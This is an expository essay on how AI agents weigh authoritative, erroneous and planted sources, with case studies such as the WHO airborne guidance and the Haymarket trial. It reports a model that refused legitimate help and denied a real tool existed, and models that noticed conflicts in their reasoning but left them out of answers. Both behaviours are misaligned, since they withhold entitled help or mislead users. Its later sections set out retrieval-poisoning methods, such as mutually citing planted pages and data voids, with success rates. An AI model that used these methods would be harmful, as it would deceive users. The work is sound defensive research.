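Similar records could cover conversations between agents. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) suggest logging each query with the asking agent's credentials and purpose. They also suggest that the other agent sign its reply and summarise which sources it used. In the bridge example, the specialist would have to disclose that 1928 came from the first agent's note. The signature would prove only that the specialist gave that summary, so an auditor would still need to compare it with the log. Marchal and colleagues also warn that detailed records of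 who wrote what could be used for surveillance.

### Withdrawing a claim after a correction

Records of origin are most useful when a source turns out to be wrong. In He and Yu's method, each stored claim v has one or more complete sets of dependencies, traced back to their roots. The claim keeps its support as long as one set survives:

v is supported ⇔ some set D satisfies the evidence policy and contains nothing revoked

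Suppose this method covered facts about bridges, and the county corrected a bridge's date in its register from 1928 to 1931. The agent's note gives two grounds for 1928, the register and a blog, but the blog's author copied the register. Both grounds depend on the old entry, so the note loses its support. If the agent used the 1928 date to conclude that the bridge is older than the mill, that conclusion loses its support too. If an engineer's log independently gave 1928, the claim would still be supported, but the software should flag the conflict with the new entry. The old records stay in the store, marked as revoked, so an auditor can still see why the agent once answered 1928.

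None of this works for the bare note "The old bridge opened in 1928". Nothing connects the note to the register, so the agent would keep using it after the correction.

Revoking a certificate is too broad a response to a single error. If an authority revoked the register's certificate over one bridge, the agent would lose every other entry as well. The signed reply with 1928 would remain valid if the certificate stayed in place, since the register did return that year on that day. An operator therefore needs dependency records to withdraw individual claims, and needs revocation for sources that have lost their keys or misrepresented where their data comes from.

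A signature on an old reply doesn't show whether the source has since been corrected, so the agent should reopen the original page to check before it reuses a stored claim that matters to the user's decision.

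## When the authoritative source is wrong

Reopening the original page catches an error only if somebody has corrected it. An authoritative source can stay wrong for months or years while evidence against it builds up elsewhere. During that time, an agent's citation of it can pass every check described so far.

### The WHO and airborne spread

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted a "fact check" on Twitter saying that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) recount in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* that the WHO also called the opposite view misinformation. The WHO held that the virus travelled mainly on hands and surfaces and in droplets that soon fall to the ground. People could protect themselves from a virus that spread this way by washing their hands and keeping their distance, but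 if it also hung in the air, they also needed ventilation, better masks and less time in crowded rooms.

The WHO was more cautious in the scientific brief it issued the next day, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). It said airborne spread might occur during procedures such as intubation, and it called for more air sampling in ordinary patient rooms. It cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China that had reported no airborne spread. It gave little weight to a laboratory study in which the virus lasted up to three hours in aerosols (fine particles that float in air), because the aerosols came from a powerful machine rather than a human cough. The WHO also noted that the US and European centres for disease control recommended airborne precautions for any care of COVID-19 patients.

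An agent that traced the tweet to the brief could therefore have given a better answer than the tweet, even in March 2020, by reporting the WHO's position, the laboratory result and the disagreement between health agencies.

The Chinese analysis was weak evidence in any case. An infected person breathes out both droplets and aerosols, and both are densest nearby, much as cigarette smoke is strongest next to the smoker. Most infections would happen at close range whichever theory was right, so a count of close-range infections has a likelihood ratio near 1. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, found that the WHO also treated close-range spread as proof of droplet transmission in its July 2020 brief, and that national agencies widely reproduced this reasoning. An agent that counted agencies would have found broad agreement,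 much of it from dependent sources.

The droplet theory went back to 1910, when the American health official Charles Chapin persuaded his field that diseases hardly ever spread through the air. On 6 July 2020, a group of 238 scientists published an open letter that challenged the theory with studies of how the virus travels. Jimenez and colleagues, Greenhalgh and colleagues, and a report by the broadcaster KPBS (2020) describe the steps by which the WHO changed its position.

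| Date | The WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | Not airborne, except during certain medical procedures |
| 7 July 2020 | Airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated places "cannot be ruled out" |
| 9 July 2020 | Nobody has demonstrated spread through aerosols from talking, coughing or breathing |
| November 2020 | Ventilation helps, with no explanation of why the advice had changed |
| 30 April 2021 | Spread through aerosols is important, without the word "airborne" |
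| December 2021 | Airborne spread is important at both short and long range, on one web page |

The correction took about 21 months, and the WHO never gave it the prominence of the original tweet. Greenhalgh and several of Jimenez's co-authors had argued for airborne spread themselves, so they aren't neutral about this history. But the WHO's outgoing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, came to a similar view. "We should have done it much earlier, based on the available evidence", she said, according to The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error it made*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) also found the UK's initial infection control guidance flawed because it had failed to consider how far the virus spread through aerosols.

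### Platforms that enforced the WHO's view

On the day of the WHO's tweet, a Facebook user posted that COVID-19 was "confirmed as airborne", that it stayed in the air for eight hours and that everybody now had to wear a mask. Facebook flagged the post, and the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated it False. *Post saying new coronavirus stays in the air for 8 hours* (Putterman, 2020) correctly said that no such mask rule existed and that the news story in the post didn't mention eight hours. Against the airborne claim, it quoted the WHO's statement that the droplets are "too heavy to hang in the air", though it added that early studies pointed the other way. Greenhalgh and colleagues later wrote that the virus stays viable in the air for up to eight hours, so the post may have been right about that by luck. According to Facebook's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*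 (2020), the company labelled and demoted posts that its fact-checkers rated false.

YouTube went further. Its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, told CNN that anything against WHO recommendations "would be a violation of our policy", according to the newspaper Dawn. By October 2020 YouTube had removed over 200,000 videos, and its rules covered videos that disputed how COVID-19 spreads, according to a World Economic Forum article (2020). Neither source gives the number that concerned airborne spread. In a letter to a US congressman that May, YouTube (2020) explained that most of the videos it had removed by then promoted dangerous remedies. It also removed videos that blamed 5G towers for the symptoms.

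The WHO was right about those remedies and towers, so siding with it by default was reasonable. But enforcing an authority's view hides the evidence that could expose the authority's mistakes, and can make a mistake last longer on the platform than at the source. In a later version of its *Medical misinformation policy*, YouTube warned that its rules might lag behind new guidance. An operator who lets an agent read only official health sites takes the same risk, because the agent would never see the open letter.

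### The Haymarket trial

In 1886 someone threw a bomb at police during a labour protest in Chicago, and the state put a group of left-wing radicals on trial. Wikipedia's article on the case said the prosecution had offered "no evidence" connecting any of them to the bombing. Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian who had studied the trial, deleted the sentence in 2009. Another editor restored it within minutes and asked for reliable sources, according to Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012).

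Messer-Kruse then cited one of his own peer-reviewed articles and verbatim trial testimony that the Library of Congress had put online. In a passage quoted by The Dish's *Wikipedia Is Not Truth* (2012), he recalls an editor telling him not to delete information "supported by the majority of sources". The editor relied on Wikipedia's policy on undue weight, under which a minority view should get less space than the majority's. Messer-Kruse tried again two years later, after publishing a book on the trial, and his edits lasted five minutes. Seton Hall University's *Does Wikipedia Tell the Truth?* repeats an editor's analogy that if 99 historians said the sky was green in 1880 and one said it was blue, Wikipedia would present blue as the minority view.

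In February 2012 he described all this in The Chronicle of Higher Education. Other editors then removed the sentence and adopted more of his changes. The testimony had been available all along, but now more people were looking at the dispute.

The editors had some reason for caution, since a stranger who interprets old documents may misread them, and this one was citing himself. But the disputed sentence was about what a court had heard, and the trial record is the authoritative source for that. Testimony from a single witness connecting a defendant with the bombing would refute the claim that there was "no evidence", however many books repeated it. Other historians' judgment should count on the harder question of whether the witness told the truth. An agent can keep the two questions separate by quoting the testimony, noting that most published accounts say there was no evidence, and leaving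 the question of guilt open.

### Retracted papers

Journals can retract a paper that is wrong, but the retraction doesn't reach every copy of the paper or any model that has already trained on it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82% of the articles, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B for 88%. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason, sometimes in detail.

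Among 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted, Thelwall counted only 28 false claims of retraction from titles and abstracts, and 55 from full texts. So a model's "yes" is worth following up. A "no" lowers the odds of a retraction by less than a fifth, because almost all valid papers get that answer, but so do at least 82% of the retracted ones. The retracted papers were prominent cases, so models probably know even less about obscure ones.

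*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a case in which a small model, OLMO-3-7B-Instruct, confidently repeated a superseded scientific claim. An agent should therefore check the current status of every paper that matters to its answer on the journal's page or in a database of retractions, because a copy on an author's website may not show that status.

### When a document contradicts a model's memory

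A model that has learned the right answer could in principle detect that a document is wrong. Researchers test this with false documents about facts the model has learned. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) summarises how the early results reversed. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to ignore the change and answer from memory. In 2024, Xie and colleagues showed that this happened because the swaps were crude. Leading models readily followed contrary evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

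Following a document that is wrong counts as a failure on ClashEval (2024) and a success on FaithEval (2025), two benchmarks that are still common reference points. ClashEval altered facts such as drug doses and Olympic records by varying amounts, and found that models gave up correct answers for the false ones over 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false value was far from the truth or when they had been confident in their own answer. FaithEval included documents that contradict common sense and counted an answer as right when it followed the document.

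The pattern persisted in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). When given only a document that contradicted a fact, nearly all the models tested followed the document at least 95% of the time, however well known the fact was. The exception was a Llama model, which did so 72% of the time for the best-known facts.

The most detailed recent test comes from Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They started with 150 hard multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote documents arguing for the wrong answers, in styles ranging from a social-media post to a scientific article.

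When given an encyclopedia-style document containing a false answer, the models adopted that answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude relied on their own knowledge instead more often than the other three. Across these questions and two older benchmarks, including FaithEval, only about a third of responses told the user that the document conflicted with the model's own knowledge. The models were misled most by the psychology documents and also flagged them least. Gemini and the two open-weight models often mentioned a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their answer to the user.

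Luo and colleagues also placed the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high. As the false documents became more plausible, the models went from flagging nearly all conflicts to flagging about 25%. Plausible errors are also the ones users are least likely to catch. However, the models rated the plausibility, and people who know the subjects might have ranked the documents differently. The models also couldn't search for a second source, as an agent normally could.

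Models can also err in the other direction, by rejecting a true document because they remember something false. *HealthContradict* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions, defines a rate for each error:

over-reliance on memory = P(wrong with a true document | wrong with no document)

vulnerability to false text = P(wrong with a false document | right with no document)

The two rates cover different questions, so an evaluation needs both. Luo and colleagues used only questions the models could already answer correctly, so their main test measures only the second rate. In a control with documents that supported the right answer, the models complied much more and flagged far fewer conflicts, but they occasionally reported a conflict that wasn't there.

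### Training a model to follow its documents

Developers who want grounded answers can reward a model for agreeing with the documents in its input. If those documents are nearly always correct, the model earns the same reward for copying them as for judging whether they are right, and copying is easier to learn. Training the model on deliberately false documents and marking their answers as correct teaches deference even more directly.

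A calculation shows when this pays off. Suppose a model knows the answer to 70% of questions. Before training, it stays wrong on 20% of the rest when given a true document, and a false document misleads it on 60% of the questions it knew. Training cuts the first rate to 5% but raises the second to 90%. Assume also that true documents never hurt and false ones never help. (The figures are invented.)

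| Share of documents that are false | Right answers before training | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 90.7% | 93.9% |
| 18% | 82.1% | 82.0% |
| 30% | 74.2% | 71.1% |

Training helps when fewer than about 18% of the documents are false. An operator who tests the agent only on correct documents would see the gain in the first row but not the loss. The test set should therefore include false documents in roughly the proportion the agent will meet, plus some extra false ones to measure the second rate accurately.

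Experiments in *Task Matters* (2025) suggest that training a model to follow documents and then telling it when to rely on memory instead would work only partly. The models did worse when they had to answer from a document that contradicted their memory. They also did worse when they had to answer from memory with a contradicting document in the prompt, though less so if the document was implausible. The same passage therefore helped or harmed performance depending on whether the task called for the document or for memory.

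### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once an authority has spoken. Joseph Raz, writing mainly about law and government in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argued that an authority's directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on, rather than being added to them. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended this idea, called *pre-emption*, to belief. On her view, if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out myself, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons on the question.

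Part of the case for pre-emption is arithmetic. Suppose an authority gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and an agent working alone gets 70%. If the agent always defers, it is right 90% of the time. If it overrules the authority whenever they disagree, it gives its own answer every time, so it is right only 70% of the time. Overruling helps only if the agent can pick out disagreements in which it is right more than half the time.

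Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set their own reasons aside can't tell when a trusted authority has gone badly wrong. If a religious leader they have always relied on tells them something monstrous, they have no reasons left to doubt it. She would treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else.

Defenders of pre-emption can answer that trust in an authority always has limits. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the mistake is obvious even if it is tiny. A total that is off by thousands may go unnoticed until somebody repeats the sum. A person can reject clear mistakes without claiming to know the subject better than the authority does. "No evidence" in the Haymarket article was a clear mistake to anyone reading the testimony.

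The two positions are easier to reconcile if we ask whether the authority has already considered the evidence. If it has, and has judged it competently, an agent that adds the same evidence to its own side counts it twice, so pre-emption gives roughly the right answer. If the authority never saw the evidence, Lackey's advice is better, because setting the evidence aside would discard information. The WHO had considered the aerosol study and given its reason for discounting it, so an agent would have had to assess that reason. The clerk who copied 1928 from the bridge's contract never saw the opening, so Lackey's advice applies there.

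### When to override a source

Suppose the county register dates the old bridge to before 1930. The agent has also found a newspaper photograph from 1930 in which the bridge has no deck, and an engineer's log that records the first traffic in 1931. Taken together, and leaving the register out, this evidence puts the odds at 20 to 1 against an opening before 1930. The register gives such a date for 95% of the bridges that did open before 1930 and for 5% of those that didn't, so its likelihood ratio is 19:

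(1 ÷ 20) × 19 = 19 ÷ 20

That is a probability of 19 in 39, or about 49%. The agent should report the conflict and not pick a side. If the register's rates were 99% and 1%, its ratio would be 99 and the odds would be 99 to 20 in favour, a probability of about 83%. The agent could then answer "probably yes", but should still mention the photograph and the log. The multiplication assumes that the register and the other evidence don't share an origin.

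Someone who follows pre-emption strictly will ignore the 20 to 1 and answer yes in both cases. Someone who weighs the evidence needs to know whether the register's ratio is 19 or 99, which is hard to find out. Even if 5% of the register's entries are wrong, a check of twenty will find no mistakes about 36% of the time. An agent that can't tell the two ratios apart should report the conflict in both cases.

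Reporting the disagreement also lets users consider how much harm each possible mistake would do them. In spring 2020, someone who learned that experts disagreed about whether COVID-19 was airborne could open a window, which would do little harm even if it turned out to be unnecessary.

The agent's own odds of 20 to 1 need the same scrutiny, especially if they come from the model's memory, since the models that Mason and Anand tested were generally more confident in their wrong answers. Suppose a model is right only three times in four when it gives odds of 20 to 1. The real odds against the register's claim are then 3 to 1, and a register with a ratio of 19 makes the odds 19 to 3 in favor of its claim, or about 86%. The overconfident agent would call the question a toss-up when the register is probably right.

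An agent that overrules a mostly correct source whenever its memory disagrees can introduce more errors than it fixes. Suppose a register has 1,000 dates, 950 of them correct, and the agent's memory disagrees with 10% of the correct dates and 60% of the wrong ones. If the agent overrules the register every time, it replaces 95 correct dates and fixes at most 30 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to at most 88.5%. If it instead looks for further evidence on those 125 dates, it is checking a group in which 24% are wrong, compared with 5% of the whole register.

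A workable rule would let an agent contradict an authoritative source only if it has evidence from outside its own memory that the user can open. The evidence must be something the authority hasn't already considered, unless the agent can show where the authority's reasoning fails. It must also outweigh a generous estimate of the authority's likelihood ratio. Even then, the agent should include the authority's position in its answer, with the date it last checked that position. In any other conflict, the agent should report both sides.

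## When sources have been planted

The clerk who copied 1928 from a building contract made an honest mistake, but someone who plants a source publishes it so that an AI system will find it and repeat a chosen claim. The planter can make sure that the page exists and states the claim plainly. An agent that cites the page passes the "according to" test, and an agent that relies on its sources faithfully will repeat the falsehood.

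A planted text has to be retrieved and then believed. Search software must return it for the right question, and the model must accept its claim over anything else it has read or remembers:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed | retrieved)

Many experiments put the planted text directly into the search results, so it is guaranteed to appear there. A 30% success rate in such a test becomes 3% on the open web if the planted text gets into the results only one time in ten.

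### Five texts among millions

Research on planted texts largely starts from *PoisonedRAG* (2024), in which Zou, Geng and colleagues picked a wrong answer to each of a set of questions. To elicit those answers, they added five texts per question to the databases of retrieval-augmented generation systems. The systems then gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. On one set of questions they did so 97% of the time, even though the database also held 2,681,468 honest texts.

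In the harder version of the test, the planter could not read the database, query the model or inspect the search component, but had to know the question in advance and be able to add texts to the database. Zou and colleagues note that anyone can add texts if the database draws on Wikipedia or the open web, and that an insider can add them to a company's private collection.

Five texts among millions can still make up a large share of the few passages that the model reads. Retrieving more passages doesn't remove the problem. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a system that retrieved 50 passages per question, and GPT-3.5 still gave the planted answer to 64–87% of the questions, depending on the set.

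Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and warn that success rates from different papers can't be used to rank attacks, because the studies differ in their targets and in what they let the planter do.

### One false article in first place

Search agents have an advantage over the systems in those tests because they can keep looking when something seems wrong. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents do this. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that no model could answer from memory. Agents attempted each of 587 questions ten times with ordinary search and ten times with a single false article at the top of the first page of results. The true answer was still available, usually in several articles, and an agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

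GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when the false article was present. Accuracy also fell for the older models, from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3, from 39.0% to 8.4% for o1 and from 27.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o. Two smaller models failed almost entirely with or without the article. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the article and 93% with it, which suggests that the questions were fair, though only a small group took part and they saw only one of the worlds.

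The agents searched only slightly more when the results included the false article. GPT-5, for example, averaged 6.61 tool calls per question, compared with 6.45 for ordinary results. The models' stated confidence stayed high even though their accuracy fell sharply. All six models came from OpenAI, and newer models had overtaken them by late 2026, so the drop in accuracy may now be a different size.

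Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents treat the first result as the most trustworthy. They never placed the false article lower on the page, so they couldn't test this.

### False evidence works better than hidden orders

Chen, Ren and colleagues did vary the position in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (June 2026). They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they planted pages promoting a product or service among real search results and counted a success when the agent recommended it. They tested six manipulated versions and one clean version of every question, for 308 cases per model.

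| What the planter manipulated | Average success |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent, hidden in a page | 0.3% |
| The summary in the search results, but not the page | 1.2% |
| False evidence, hidden in a page | 2.4% |
| One page that looks like an institution's | 14.2% |
| Three seemingly separate pages that agree | 24.8% |
| An institutional page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

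The models almost never obeyed hidden instructions, which developers train them to refuse. The more successful pages contained evidence instead of instructions, and the model drew the conclusion itself.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the promoted products, GPT-5.4-mini recommended them in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one seemingly independent page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating one page made little difference, unlike in the earlier tests of open-weight models. Moving the three pages up or down the results made no significant difference either, which counts against the idea that ranking first is what matters, at least for this model.

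Planted pages can also influence an agent's answer without getting the product recommended. When the pages cited one another and the agent didn't recommend the product, its answer still moved noticeably towards the planter's aim in 15.0% of cases. A test that counts only outright recommendations would miss these cases.

### Claims that no honest page mentions

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when agents also talk to one another. They invented 540 claims about things that don't exist, such as a Xiaomi wristband called the Rowan. In each trial, six agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a small simulated web. Only one had instructions to promote the claim, and it added articles to the web. Agents that came to accept the claim then published articles of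 their own.

Without any of this, the models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, acceptance among the five ordinary agents averaged 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, an open model. Most of the increase came from the articles. For the small model Qwen3-8B, acceptance was 85.0% with web search alone and 27.5% with conversation alone. Stopping the promoter halfway barely changed the results in the two small models tested this way, because the articles and notes remained.

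In a side test from the study, Qwen3-8B judged each claim once from ten search results, with no discussion. With one fabricated document among the ten, it accepted 88.1% of the claims, and with five or more it accepted at least 98.0%. When only one document was fabricated, the other nine covered related topics but never mentioned the invented thing, so nothing in the results contradicted the claim.

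The model that writes the planted articles may also matter. Claude Opus 5's acceptance rate was 10.0% when Qwen3-8B, a weaker writer, wrote the false articles, compared with 47.2% when Opus 5 wrote them itself. However, the Qwen3-8B test used only 100 of the claims, and two Llama models had higher acceptance rates with Qwen3-8B's articles than with Opus 5's.

The experiments give the planter very different advantages.

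| Study | What the planter can do | Ranking | Honest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Add five texts per question, knowing the question | The texts must compete for a place | In the database |
| Shah and Ozgur | Publish one article per question | First place guaranteed | In several articles |
| Chen and colleagues | Publish one to three pages, but not on government, university or Wikipedia sites | A place guaranteed for the question and likely follow-ups | In the other results |
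| Yu and colleagues | Publish articles and message other agents | The texts compete, but only they mention the invented name | None about the invented thing |

A false date planted for a famous battle competes with thousands of pages that give the correct one. The last row is closer to the case of an invented product or disease, which few or no other pages would mention.

### A disease, a championship and a wristband

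Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease in early 2024 to see whether language models would filter it out. The disease, "bixonimania", supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spent too much time at a screen. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers released without peer review.

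Anyone who read the preprints could have told they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The papers listed funding from the Galactic Triad and *The Lord of the Rings*, and their acknowledgements included colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. At least one contained a statement that the whole paper was made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these users had asked only about discoloured eyelids, without naming the condition. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) was posted on 6 May, according to the preprint server, so the April answers must have drawn on the blog posts or the other preprint, though academic formatting may have helped fool chatbots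 later.

People repeated it as well. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints as genuine in an article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted the article. Until the retraction, the article could have passed for an independent source. The server withdrew the preprint on 10 April 2026, after almost two years.

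Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, ran a quicker test in early 2026. He published a page on his website ranking technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating his ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

Some people plant sources for money. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation into paid services that filled the web with promotional articles for a nonexistent smart wristband. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice.

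In all three cases, the planter chose a subject that nobody honest had written about. Researchers call such a gap a data void. The planted page doesn't need to rank above honest pages or be more convincing than them, because there are none.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Data voids are also central to a disagreement about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes enormous amounts of pro-Kremlin material in many languages but has few human readers. Some observers concluded that the material was intended for AI systems.

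NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI developers among others, tested ten chatbots in March 2025. It asked them about 15 false stories that the network had spread, each in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone trying to produce propaganda would ask. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 33% of answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Misinformation Review. They asked four chatbots 13 questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, in most cases with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. They found little sign that the network had trained chatbots to favour its claims. When its pages did turn up, it was usually because reliable outlets had published little on the subject.

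Both results can be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that chatbots repeat a falsehood in 40% of answers when only the planter has covered the subject, and in 2% otherwise. An audit would find a rate of about 32% if 80% of its questions were on subjects only the planter had covered, and about 6% if 10% were. NewsGuard chose stories that the network had already pushed, and wrote a third of its prompts in the role of a propagandist. Its figure is a fair warning about the network's chosen subjects but a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user will see these falsehoods.

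A later audit supports this explanation. In 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in response to just over a tenth of the neutral questions and about a quarter of the hostile ones. These figures include answers that cited a source in order to reject it.

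NewsGuard's broader audits of false news stories suggest that searching can lead chatbots to repeat falsehoods. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, while the share in which the chatbot declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Chatbots that had once said they didn't know about recent events could now look them up, and some of what they found was false.

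### The arithmetic of planting

Planting lowers the value of a report even when the page in question is honest, because a reader can't tell which pages are planted. Take the local historian again, whose rates of 80% for true claims and 20% for false ones make a claim 80% likely from even odds. Now suppose that in 30% of the cases where such a claim is false, a planter manages to put it in front of the agent. The false-report rate becomes

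0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

and the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 0.8 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.8. The claim is now about 65% likely.

Adding sources helps only if the planter has to capture each one separately. If one planter can capture three at once, the probability that all three report a false claim is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.306

If the claim is true, all three sources report it with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so three agreeing reports make the claim 63% likely, slightly less likely than a single report would.

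| Planter's success when the claim is false | One report | Three reports, captured separately | Three reports, captured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 30% | 65% | 86% | 63% |
| 50% | 57% | 70% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | 41% |

In the bottom right corner, unanimous agreement counts against the claim. Three honest sources with these error rates would all report a true claim only about half the time, while the planter produces unanimous agreement in three out of four cases where the claim is false. An auditor shouldn't apply this result to ordinary agreement, because honest pages agree more often than they do in this model. But it explains why Gemini 3 Flash went wrong as the planted pages multiplied. Gemini treated them as separate captures when one planter had written them all.

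The planter's success rate depends on the subject, because planting takes effort and people do it where they stand to gain. Hardly anyone gains from a false date for an old bridge, so the first row of the table probably applies. For claims about a dietary supplement or a candidate in a close election, an auditor should assume a higher rate. The auditor should ask who would want the claim believed if it were false and whether they could have published the page, the same question that exposed the mayor's letter.

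### Filters and votes

Filtering works only if planted text differs detectably from genuine text. Bin Munir and colleagues place three filters between the search component and the model. The first groups the retrieved passages by meaning and keeps the largest group. The second looks for structural traces of known attacks. The third uses a language model to check whether a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, and by default it runs only when the first two disagree.

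On the three sets of questions, the filters cut the planter's success rate from 67%, 87% and 64% to 3%, 14% and 4%. Accuracy under attack rose from 13–33% to 58–76%. On two sets, this was within six points of the accuracy with no attack. On the third, where an answer combines facts from several documents, it was 16 points lower, because the filters also discarded passages that had not been planted.

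Planters who knew about the filters did better, succeeding in 32% of cases on one set when they reworded their texts to avoid the second filter. Running the third filter every time reduced that to 15% but added 16–19 seconds per question. These tests used GPT-3.5, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

The third filter is also limited by the model's memory. When that memory contains nothing about a subject, the filter lets the document through, so it would offer little protection against documents about a newly invented disease.

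Another approach is voting. In RobustRAG, the model considers each passage separately and software then combines the results, so a few planted passages can't outweigh the rest. If honest passages sufficiently outnumber planted ones, the designers can prove that certain answers will stay correct whatever the planted passages contain. According to Xu and colleagues, this guarantee covered 69–71% of questions on a multiple-choice set and 31–38% on the version with open answers.

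This defence can make a system much less accurate. When Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version on questions that require combining several documents, the planter succeeded only 1% of the time, but the system answered only 5% of the questions correctly. They used an aggressive setting, and gentler ones give up some protection to gain accuracy. The problem is partly inherent, because a method that isolates each passage struggles with answers that depend on two of them.

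Voting also can't make up for a lack of reliable pages on a subject. If one page describes bixonimania and nine others don't mention it, that page's claim gets the only vote. If someone plants a claim on three sites they run and only two honest pages cover the subject, the planted claim wins three to two. A system that votes should therefore count each origin once, however many pages come from it.

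Xu and colleagues found that researchers rarely test such defences against attackers who know about them. They also counted 42 attacks that begin by planting content before any search takes place, but only four defences that start at that stage, for instance by checking where a document came from before admitting it to the collection.

### Trusted lists and honest small sources

An operator can avoid most of this by limiting the agent to a list of approved sites. The list works as long as planters can't publish on those sites and the sites don't repeat what planters publish elsewhere. Neither condition held for Bixonimania, which was posted on a preprint server and then repeated in a peer-reviewed journal. The toaster hoax reached national newspapers.

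Labelling the approved pages does little. When Yu and colleagues marked every original page of their simulated web as an official source, acceptance of the false claims fell from 84.4% to 83.4%. The official pages didn't mention the invented things, so an agent had nothing to weigh against the planted articles. A strict list of approved pages would have kept those articles out.

But a strict list also keeps out the historian's blog, the recorded interview and the only website about a village game. Whether the list is worth that loss depends on the subject, as an invented comparison shows. The comparison assumes that a planter succeeds on 30% of the questions they target, and that the list blocks every attempt.

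| For 1,000 questions about | Targeted by planters | False answers the list prevents | Answers found only on small honest sites, and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local history | 20 | 6 | 150 |
| Dietary supplements | 400 | 120 | 20 |

The operator should use the list for supplements and not for local history.

A model can be too suspicious even without a list. Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents. When three planted pages promoted an add-on that didn't exist, GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it in all ten cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. With clean search results, GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten properly, but Claude never gave a useful answer, and in eight cases it denied that OpenClaw or the add-on route was legitimate. An operator who measured only resistance to planting would have missed this problem and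 given Claude a perfect score. The problem may be narrow, since Claude didn't reject the few other developer tools that the researchers tried.

### Warnings, corrections and further search

The easiest defence is to tell the model to be careful. Chen and colleagues told three of the more vulnerable models to scrutinise and cross-check their sources, and the planter's success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6%, from 20.1% to 12.9% and from 17.4% to 6.1%. In the network study, a reminder to think independently lowered acceptance from 84.4% to 79.7%.

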